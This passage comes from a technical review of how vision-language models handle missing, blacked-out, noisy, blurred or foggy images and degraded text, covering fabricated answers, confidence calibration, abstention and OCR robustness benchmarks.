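The boundary between Language Shortcut and Visual Sycophancy depends heavily on the VNS threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of Visual Sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. The totals for invented answers depend on the judge but not on either threshold. About a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is literally true when the image is black.

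Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation commit to fabricated answers more often. Visual Sycophancy rises with size in two families, from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama-3.2-Vision. But the total share of invented answers rose only in Llama, from 45.8% to 76.4%. In Qwen2.5-VL it fell slightly, from 45.8% to 40.4%, because the larger model had far fewer Language Shortcuts. Both large models also ran in a compressed 4-bit format while the small ones did not, so the effects of size and compression can't be separated. The difference between generations is much clearer, since Qwen3-VL-8B is about as big as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but invents a tenth as many answers. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training are responsible, but they can't separate these from other changes.

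For the human check, two people outside the research read 150 pairs of replies without seeing the scores. LAD separated replies that acknowledged a problem with the image from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.885 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). VNS predicted whether the answer changed or disappeared, with an AUC of 0.749. Of 25 replies in the Visual Sycophancy group, 20 gave a direct answer with no sign that anything was wrong, though with so few replies the true share could be from about 60% to 90%.

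Hong and Quan tried to reduce this behaviour by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its reply to the photograph over its reply to the black image, but invented answers rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They think the model memorised the preferred wording without learning to use the image. A simpler explanation is that many of the replies the training discouraged were probably refusals, because Hong and Quan chose the training examples with an earlier version of their classification, which mislabelled many refusals as Visual Sycophancy.

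### Mirages

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "mirage" in *Mirage* for cases where a model describes an image that the user never supplied, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is making an assumption. This differs from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds unsupported details to an image it did receive.

One test of how often models describe images they were not given used 200 open questions (ten in each of 20 categories), such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants received the questions with no image and no further instructions. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions commonly used in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. These models have since had successors, which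 may behave differently.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that were missing, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases taken together were more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asking for a diagnosis may itself suggest that something is wrong, but a patient whose photograph failed to upload could still be given a diagnosis based on no image.

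Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that accuracy without images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. They state that in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts from a later step conflict with this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of 2,000 questions (37.9%) correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

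The wording of a no-image test also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, telling it this lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as though an image exists can draw on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when openly guessing. A no-image baseline can therefore come out too low if the prompt mentions the missing image.

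### Mirages when the image is present

A model might also ignore an image it has received, and its answer alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal vectors of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers first ran each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image mirage-like. If the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image, they labelled the reply with the image non-mirage. They left out the remaining cases. The label is only a proxy, because a model can use a picture properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

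Next they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. The rewording sometimes changed a reply's label, which gave pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They trained probes to tell the two labels apart using activations from the models' residual stream, the main sequence of vectors passed between layers. As a check, they also trained a simple classifier on the words alone. The table shows results for training on these pairs and testing on separate replies, half of them mirage-like, so chance is 50%.

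| Model and benchmark | Words only | Linear probe, image present | Linear probe, difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The high scores in the last column are partly circular. Those probes use the activations with the image minus the activations without it. The label depends on whether the model declined in the run without the image, so the probe has indirect access to the answer it is supposed to predict. In the middle column, which is the fairer test, the advantage over the words alone is 1 to 13 points. The signal seems real for VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, and weak elsewhere.

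Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases the text is enough to answer the question, and the model ignores the image. In others the text is too thin, and the model forms something like a false picture internally. They measure how much the question's wording helps by

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $Q_\emptyset$ an empty question such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the wording makes the right answer less likely. The models still produce mirages there, which suggests to Ben-Levi and colleagues that a false picture takes the place of textual clues.

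That does not show that a false picture exists. They found no detectable mirage signal in the vision encoder or the projector, so any such picture would have to form inside the language model. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and note that only interventions on the activations could confirm it. Degraded images would be a useful test, since a false picture should become more likely as the real image becomes harder to make out.

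### Noise images and leading questions

The HALLUCINOGEN benchmark shows how strongly the form of a question affects what models invent. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) asked models about objects that may not be in the picture. They asked where the object is (localisation), what surrounds it (context), and what would change if someone removed it (counterfactual).

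In one experiment they replaced the pictures with Gaussian noise, so that every reply should have denied that the object was there.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| Context | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Counterfactual | 10.1% | 12.5% |

Seth and colleagues see a strong bias towards "yes", but their scoring may exaggerate it. They searched the replies for words such as "no", "not" and "never", so "this looks like random static" would count as accepting the object. A model can also discuss what removing a car would do, in answer to a counterfactual question, without claiming to see one. On ordinary photographs, telling four models to answer "no" if the object was absent changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it slightly.

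Both models in the noise test are old, and Qwen3-VL's near-total refusal on noise shows that the behaviour is avoidable. But most of Hong and Quan's questions were less leading, so a newer model might do worse on "What is next to the car?"

### Stated confidence as accuracy falls

An invented answer does less harm if the model also reports low confidence. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence as a percentage. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities to the images for 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

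On the easy questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy for every corruption and severity. Accuracy declined slightly as the images got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable. On the hard questions, the gap was wider and grew more clearly. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%. Heavy blur led Claude 3 Opus to place a bridge in Kyoto at Lake Como, in Italy, and its stated confidence for that photograph was never below 60%.

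The researchers summarise the gap as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

the average difference between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin $B_m$. They then fitted straight lines to see whether the error grows with severity. On the hard questions, severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation in all nine combinations of model and corruption. On the easy ones the range was 11% to 93%, and only noise gave a close fit, for Gemini (93%) and Claude (88%). These percentages describe how well six points fit a line and don't measure how large the error is.

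The small samples also inflate the measured calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answered 29 questions with 50% confidence would show an error of about 7 points by chance. Refusals leave fewer scored answers at high severity, which increases this chance error, so a small part of the trend may be an artefact.

GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error, and it also refused the hard questions much more often than the other models did. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from both accuracy and confidence because a refusal is neither right nor wrong. A model that refuses questions it would have got wrong therefore looks better calibrated, which is fair if the refusals are justified.

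The models did worst on the counting tasks, where they had to give a 95% confidence interval for the true number. Usually, fewer than 25% of the intervals contained the true number, even with clean images. The models' best guesses were often close, but the intervals around them were far too narrow. Out of 208 requests each, GPT-4V declined nine, Gemini two and Claude none.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still worth copying because this is the only one of these experiments that measures confidence on images that retain some of their content.

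### Visual contrastive decoding

If the language prior causes invented answers, one remedy is to measure the prior and subtract it. Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this while the model is writing. At each step the model scores the possible next tokens twice, with the original image $v$ and with a copy $v'$ buried in noise. If $\ell$ denotes the scores before their conversion into probabilities, the method picks the next token from

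$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, Q) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v', Q)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. A token that scores high even with the noisy copy probably owes its score to the prior, so it loses ground. The method also discards tokens that were very unlikely with the original image, because subtraction could otherwise promote nonsense.

With two candidate answers, only the difference between their scores matters. Let $d$ be the lead of soccer over volleyball with the original image, and $d'$ its lead with the noisy copy. The new lead is

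$$d + \alpha\,(d - d').$$

Suppose $d = -0.4$, which gives volleyball a 60% probability, and $d' = -1.6$, because the prior favours volleyball even more strongly. With $\alpha = 1$, the new lead is $-0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8$, which gives soccer a 69% probability.

The same formula shows why the method is least useful for badly degraded images. Suppose blur lowers $d$ to $-1.2$. The new lead is $-1.2 + 0.4 = -0.8$, so volleyball still scores higher. If the photograph is already as uninformative as the noisy copy, then $d = d'$ and the subtraction changes nothing, because the method can only amplify evidence that is still in the image.

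A more serious objection comes from results on newer models. The method depends on a noisy image bringing out the prior, but Qwen3-VL-32B declines to answer almost every question about such an image. The noisy copy then raises the score of a refusal, so subtracting its scores makes a refusal less likely in the final output. Suppose a refusal leads the best content answer by 0.5 on a badly blurred photograph and by 3.0 on the noisy copy. With $\alpha = 1$, the refusal's new lead is $0.5 + (0.5 - 3.0) = -2.0$, and the model gives a content answer with 88% probability. The method could thus turn a justified refusal into an invented answer. This is an inference from the formula and Hong and Quan's results. A test on degraded photographs would have to count refusals separately to detect the effect. Seth and colleagues mention visual contrastive decoding but tested two training-based remedies instead,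 which left accuracy on counterfactual questions at 48% and 55%.

### Do forced-choice questions exaggerate the problem?

In a multiple-choice test, a model has to pick an option even if the picture is black. The usual scoring gives zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer lost $c$ points and a right one earned 1, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold is 50%, so a blind guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right, would lower the expected score.

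Forced-choice questions inflate some of the figures above. Random guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no test like VQA-RAD. A model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them would therefore keep 67% of its accuracy by Asadi and colleagues' measure, even though it had not invented any image content.

Chance also affects their proposed fix, B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of the tested models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer on

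$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

of the questions, and among five options on 49%. Much of what B-Clean removes may therefore be sound questions that somebody guessed. Asadi and colleagues do warn that a high removal rate doesn't prove a benchmark is poor.

However, models also invent answers when they aren't forced to choose from fixed options. The questions behind the 60% mirage rate were open-ended, as were those GPT-4V answered by confidently describing a noisy image of a sheep. Hong and Quan's models could refuse in their own words but still invented answers for nearly half of the black images. Leading questions may matter more than fixed options, since asking which fracture is visible presupposes a fracture, with or without a list of choices.

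It is unknown how much degrading an image increases invented content. The large corruption benchmarks rely mainly on multiple choice, so they can't distinguish a model that guesses only because it must pick an option from one that would describe the invented detail to a user unprompted. Researchers could measure this by asking the same questions about the same corrupted photographs with fixed options, with an added option such as "the image is too unclear to tell", and as open-ended questions. They would also need people to mark which questions remain answerable at each severity, because a model that always chose the extra option would invent nothing but be useless.

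## Whether models notice and report poor image quality

Researchers test separately whether a model can recognise a corruption, judge its severity, rate the image's quality, and decline to answer when the image is unreadable. Given a blurred photograph of a medicine label, a model could do the first three and still state a dose that nobody could read from it. It could also decline to answer without being able to say what is wrong with the picture.

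| Ability | Typical test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the degradation | choose from a list of distortions | the one that the software applied |
| Judging its strength | choose a severity level | the level that the software used |
| Rating quality | score images, or pick the better of two | agreement with people's ratings or choices |
| Declining to answer | mix answerable and unanswerable questions | decline only the unanswerable ones |

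### Naming a degradation and judging its strength

Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) tested the first two abilities together in *DistortBench*. They applied 27 types of distortion at five levels to 100 photographs and asked 18 models to pick the correct type and level from four options, such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3". The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

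Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 images. Their majority vote scored 65.7%, but that figure excludes the 9% of images on which no two of them agreed, and those images were probably harder than average. The best model is therefore about as good as one trained person at this task.

The strength of a distortion is harder to judge than its type. The three people picked the right type 83.6% of the time and the right strength 69.9% of the time. Guessing gives about 50% for each, because two of the four options have the right type and two have the right strength. When models got the strength wrong, they usually chose one that was too mild. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% on the faintest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest. Reasoning at length before answering lowered the score in four of five pairs of models, by 2 to 8 points.

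Someone who noticed a pattern in the answer options could also answer most of the questions without looking at the pictures. One wrong option repeats the correct type, another repeats the correct level, and the last normally shares neither. In the published example, "Gaussian blur" and "Level 3" each appear twice, and only the correct option contains both. The models' scores suggest that they don't fully exploit this pattern, but a no-image baseline would show how much it helps them.

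A benchmark of remote-sensing images, which usually come from satellites or aircraft, shows a similar gap between noticing a problem and grading it. *SenseBench* (2026) divides its questions about image quality into three types:

| | "Whether" | "What" | "How" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.2% | 80.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |

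The "how" questions probably come closest to judging strength. Gemini scores within four points of people on "whether" questions but 30 points below them on "how" questions.

### Rating quality as people do

Q-Bench (2023) introduced questions about image quality for multimodal models. Its successor, *Q-Bench+* (2024), tests how well they perceive, describe and assess low-level properties of single images and image pairs. Models from 2024 and 2025 did fairly well on such questions. *LLaVA-Assessor* (2026) reports scores of 78.9% for GPT-4o and 79.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 1,495 questions in LLVisionQA-test.

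Ratings need a different measure, because a model may score images from 0 to 100 while people used a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers usually compare the order of the images with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$, and no two of the $n$ images tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose people rank five photographs from 1 to 5 and a model swaps the second and third. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The value ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Human ratings don't agree perfectly either. Goyal and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.923 between crowd ratings from the collection that supplied most of their distortions and ratings from an earlier laboratory study.

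Recent general-purpose models agree only moderately with experts when they compare images on a stated criterion. In *VisionQ* (2026), which uses the outputs of computer-vision methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 69% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 63%, compared with 32% for guessing.

Developers can also train a model specifically for rating. A language model predicts words, so one approach turns people's average scores into verbal levels. Q-Align, an early system of this type, fine-tunes a multimodal model on such levels. For illustration, take five levels from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5). A photograph with an average rating of 3.8 gets the training answer "good". At test time, the probabilities that the model gives to the five words turn back into a number:

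$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k.$$

With 10% for "excellent", 60% for "good" and 30% for "fair", the score is 3.8. The conversion loses some detail, since photographs rated 3.6 and 4.4 have the same target word.

Newer systems use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a reply, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *VisualQuality-R1* (2025) uses a version called learning to rank, which trains the model to order images by quality. This makes it easier to combine datasets, because a score of 70 out of 100 in one needn't mean the same as 3.5 out of 5 in another. *Q-Insight* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning. Its model can compare two images without training on comparisons, although training on a small number of labelled pairs improves it further.

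### Photographs taken by blind people

A quality rating doesn't show whether a photograph is good enough to answer a particular question. The VizWiz dataset can be used to study this with real photographs. Blind people took them with a phone app and recorded a spoken question about each one, such as what type of soup a can contained. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected ten answers from crowd workers for each of about 31,000 questions. The workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if the picture didn't contain the answer. About 28% of the questions had no answer.

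For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five workers label the flaws in each of 39,181 of these photographs. At least two workers reported bad framing in 55.6% of them and blur in 41.0%, and 14.8% were so poor that at least two workers couldn't recognise the content. About 40% of photographs with an obstruction or bad lighting were unrecognisable, compared with 8.3% of those that needed rotating.

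Of the questions about unrecognisable photographs, 58.7% were unanswerable, compared with about 23% for the rest (calculated from the published shares). Poor quality therefore makes a question much more likely to be unanswerable, but about 70% of the unanswerable questions came with a photograph that people could recognise. These questions were often unanswerable because the thing the user asked about was outside the frame.

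Chiu and colleagues also ran five older quality-scoring programs on the photographs. The scores for recognisable and unrecognisable pictures overlapped so heavily that none of the programs could separate the two groups. One reason may be that the trained programs had learned mostly from artificially distorted images. Another may be that an ugly photograph can still show the object clearly enough to name it. Newer models may separate the groups better, but a high rank correlation with human ratings wouldn't guarantee that.

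Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested more recent models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. Sighted researchers could identify every product. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Model | No flaws | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
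| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |

These losses are much larger than most losses from software corruption in VLM-RobustBench, though the tasks and models also differ. The scores don't show whether a model invented a brand or admitted that the label was illegible, and the prompt's instruction to avoid vague language may have discouraged such admissions. There appear to be no published figures for how often models from 2025 and 2026 decline to answer VizWiz's unanswerable questions.

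When a model declines to answer a question about a photograph, blind and low-vision users also need to know what is wrong with the photograph. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 such users, and only six felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a tool had rejected a photograph. One respondent wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". The earlier system in *Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022) uses a separate classifier to predict whether a photograph is unrecognisable and which of six flaws it has, so the user knows what to change.

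### The cost of letting a model decline

The most detailed evidence on models declining to answer comes from *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs, making distant objects fainter than near ones. They give the fog's density as visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Five small open models had to identify an object inside a red box from four options. In a second run, the models could also choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in a third, "I don't know".

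| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B: accuracy | "Too unclear" | "I don't know" | Qwen3-VL-4B: accuracy | "Too unclear" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 99% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 8% | 1% | 97% | 12% | 3% |
| 31 m | 92% | 18% | 3% | 93% | 26% | 12% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 44% | 19% | 74% | 64% | 41% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 85% | 53% | 41% | 95% | 88% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 93% | 64% | 31% | 100% | 100% |

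Accuracy here is for the run in which the models had to answer. Both models decline to answer more often as accuracy falls. InternVL3.5-2B and a small Gemma 4 model behave similarly.

In moderate fog, letting models decline to answer loses a substantial number of correct answers. At 31 metres, the 4B model gets only 7% of the questions wrong when it has to answer, but it declines 26% when it can. It therefore declines at least 19% of all questions even though it answers them correctly when it has to. For the 2B model, this share is at least 10%. SmolVLM2, the fifth model, chose "too unclear" for 96% of the photographs without added fog, although it identified 85% of the objects when it had to answer.

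Wording matters most for the 2B model, which at 7.8 metres declines 85% of the questions with one phrase and 53% with the other. A model might choose "The image is too unclear" because it describes the foggy picture, without estimating whether its own answer would be right.

The type of question has an even larger effect. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box belonged to a particular category, with "yes", "no" and "too unclear" as the options, the 2B model declined only 1% of the questions at 7.8 metres. No model except SmolVLM2 declined more than 10%. In the thickest fog, the models answered "no" to almost everything. A developer who tested only multiple-choice identification would greatly overestimate how often these models decline yes-or-no questions.

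These results come from small models, artificial fog and estimated distances, so the visibility figures are approximate. They also show that a standard corruption benchmark can miss the problem. The researchers estimate that ImageNet-C's five fog levels correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres, where accuracy has barely begun to fall.

Models seldom decline to answer without an explicit option to do so. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three frontier models on 2,079 questions and found that they rarely declined under standard prompting. They declined when the evidence was missing altogether, but attempted an answer when it was degraded or contradictory. The study concludes that models need training in when to abstain, and that better prompts won't be enough. The fog results partly conflict with this, since adding a single option to decline had a large effect. However, that effect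 depended on wording and question type, so the option is an unreliable safeguard.

Free-text replies need finer scoring because they can include both a warning that a label is hard to read and a guess at its text. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurs one element of a scientific figure and records separately whether the reply mentions the problem, whether it gives a specific value, and whether that value is correct. A cautious reader may find a guess with a warning more useful than a bare refusal.

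### Whether noticing the damage changes the answer

Models may detect poor visibility but still report high confidence in their answers. At 7.8 metres in the fog experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "too unclear" for 85% of the questions when that option was available. Without the option, it was right 38% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 90%. Telling it to "give a low number" if the image was unclear didn't help; its confidence was then 92% on a subset of the photographs.

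Models also predict that blur will hurt their performance. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed models examples of degraded images and asked how many of 100 such questions they would get right. Of 25 models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their score, and 23 overestimated the drop, often predicting a score of zero. For nearly every model, the average drop of the other models predicted its results better than its own estimate did. Models seem able to predict that blur is generally harmful, but not how much it will affect them.

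Models often answer questions about badly degraded images without mentioning the poor quality. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and found that three models kept many of their original answers throughout, even when object outlines were no longer distinguishable. Some of those answers may have been right because the question or the remaining colours gave enough information, but the models didn't consistently report that the image was unreadable.

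No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model answers a question about an image differently when it is first asked about the image's quality in the same conversation. Robust-R1 trains a model to name the degradation before it answers, which changes the model as well as the order of the questions.

Fauzan and Surya suggest a separate program that estimates visibility and stops the model from answering when it is too poor, but they haven't tested one. On VizWiz, even a perfect detector of unrecognisable photographs would catch only 30% of the unanswerable questions. It would also block questions that people could answer despite the poor photograph, which make up about 6% of all questions when calculated from the same shares. The program would therefore have to consider the question too, since someone who only wants to know the colour of a shirt may not need a sharp picture.

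## Reading text in degraded documents and screenshots

A photograph can be sharp enough to show a receipt on a table but too blurred to show the total. The strokes of printed text are often only a few pixels wide when they reach the vision encoder, so slight blur can make an 8 look like a 3. One wrong digit can make the whole answer wrong. If a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 10% of ten-digit account numbers wrong. Words are easier to read because spelling limits the options. A smudged "invo?ce" has only one sensible reading, while the missing digit in "£1,?40" could be anything from 0 to 9.

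### Garbage and plausible substitutes

Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) works mainly from the shapes of characters. Given a smudged receipt, it may return "T0ta1 £l,8#0", which is visibly garbled. A multimodal language model is more likely to return "Total £1,340", because it favours text that resembles other receipts. The user can't tell from this answer that one digit was a guess. Conventional OCR can also return a neat but wrong digit. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B reporting values that don't appear in a degraded image, and attributes such errors to the language prior.

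Conventional OCR does poorly on many phone photographs, so going back to it isn't a good solution. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2025) tested small multimodal models as replacements on blurred and shadowed photographs of printed ultrasound reports. It measured the accuracy of numbers separately from that of the whole transcription, which makes sense because a wrong measurement in these reports matters more than a misspelt word.

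### OCR-Robust

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduced OCR-Robust, a set of 812 questions that require reasoning about text in an image. Of these, 482 are about documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting, screenshots and written maths problems, and the other 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The researchers applied five corruptions at three severities: glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow, and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue layers 3 to 5 pixels apart.

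Their three measures start from a model's clean accuracy $A$ and its accuracy $A_k$ under each of the 15 conditions:

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \min\left(\frac{A_k}{A},\,1\right), \qquad \text{WCR} = \frac{\min_k A_k}{A}, \qquad \text{CRI} = \sqrt[3]{A \cdot \text{RCR} \cdot \text{WCR}}.$$

RCR is the average share of clean-image accuracy that a model keeps across corrupted conditions, WCR is the share it keeps in its worst condition, and CRI is the geometric mean of RCR, WCR and clean accuracy. On charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 78.2% with clean images. Its RCR is 89.2% and its WCR is 62.4%, so its accuracy falls to 48.8% in the worst condition. Its CRI is $\sqrt[3]{0.782 \times 0.892 \times 0.624} = 0.758$.

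The table shows eight of the 18 systems. The last two use PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a small multimodal model specialised in reading text, to transcribe the image, and a language model to answer from the transcription alone.

| System | Documents: clean | RCR | WCR | CRI | Charts, tables, diagrams: clean | RCR | WCR | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 79.1% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 0.902 | 69.7% | 97.7% | 87.0% | 0.840 |
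| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 0.901 | 71.5% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 0.816 | 71.8% | 87.6% | 71.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.808 | 49.7% | 93.1% | 76.2% | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 89.2% | 62.4% | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 90.3% | 77.0% | 0.722 | 49.4% | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.660 |
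| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 65.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 0.787 | 48.8% | 91.0% | 66.5% | 0.666 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 90.2% | 75.3% | 0.711 | 26.4% | 98.2% | 80.5% | 0.593 |

Only Gemini clearly fits Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that proprietary models lead in robustness. On documents, both GPT models have a lower index than the open Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

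Replacing the image with a transcription lowers Gemini's clean accuracy by 14 points on documents and 21 points on charts, tables and diagrams. The second loss makes sense because plain text can't fully convey the height of a line on a chart or the shape of a triangle. The pipeline with GPT-5.1 keeps 98.2% of its accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, mainly because that accuracy is so low to begin with.

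Retention understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, its accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams in the worst condition rose from about 31% to 45%. Its worst-case retention still fell from 63.2% to 59.4%, because its clean accuracy rose proportionally more, from 49.4% to 76.1%.

Worst-case retention also depends partly on chance, because the lowest of 15 noisy scores is usually one that chance has lowered. If chance moves each score by about 2.5 points, the lowest will fall about 4 points below the average even when all 15 conditions are equally harmful. That is far too little to explain the 30-point gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's clean and worst scores, but it could explain many of the small differences between models.

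Corruption reduces accuracy more on charts, tables and diagrams than on documents. Across the 18 systems, worst-case retention averages 83% on documents and 69% on the others (calculated from the published scores). The colour shift is a major cause, and at its highest severity several models lose over 40% of their clean accuracy. Reading a chart may require matching a line to a legend by colour, or following strokes that the shift has split into coloured fringes. However, the shift is a fixed number of pixels, so if the chart images are smaller than the document images, it damages them more, which would explain part of the difference.

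The severity of the final corruptions is hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues chose the five types from 18 candidates in a pilot with 100 questions and six models. They left out pixelation because it made the text unreadable at moderate severity. In the pilot, glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 45% relative to clean images, Gaussian noise by 12% and fog by 4%. The five chosen types averaged a 30% loss in the pilot, but only about 6% on documents and 9% on other images in the full benchmark. The final settings are probably milder than the pilot's, though the questions and models also differ.

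In tests of paired corruptions on GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered its score on documents by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Most other pairs were closer to additive or milder. Real photographs often have several defects at once, so tests of single corruptions may miss some of the worst cases.

### Photographed and rescanned pages

In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) captured each of the 1,355 pages of an existing benchmark, OmniDocBench, in five ways. They scanned printed copies and used phones to photograph pages that were warped, badly lit, tilted or displayed on a screen. Models had to parse each page into structured text, including its tables and formulas. The score, out of 100, is the average for text, tables and formulas.

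| Model | Scan | Warped | Screen photo | Bad lighting | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |

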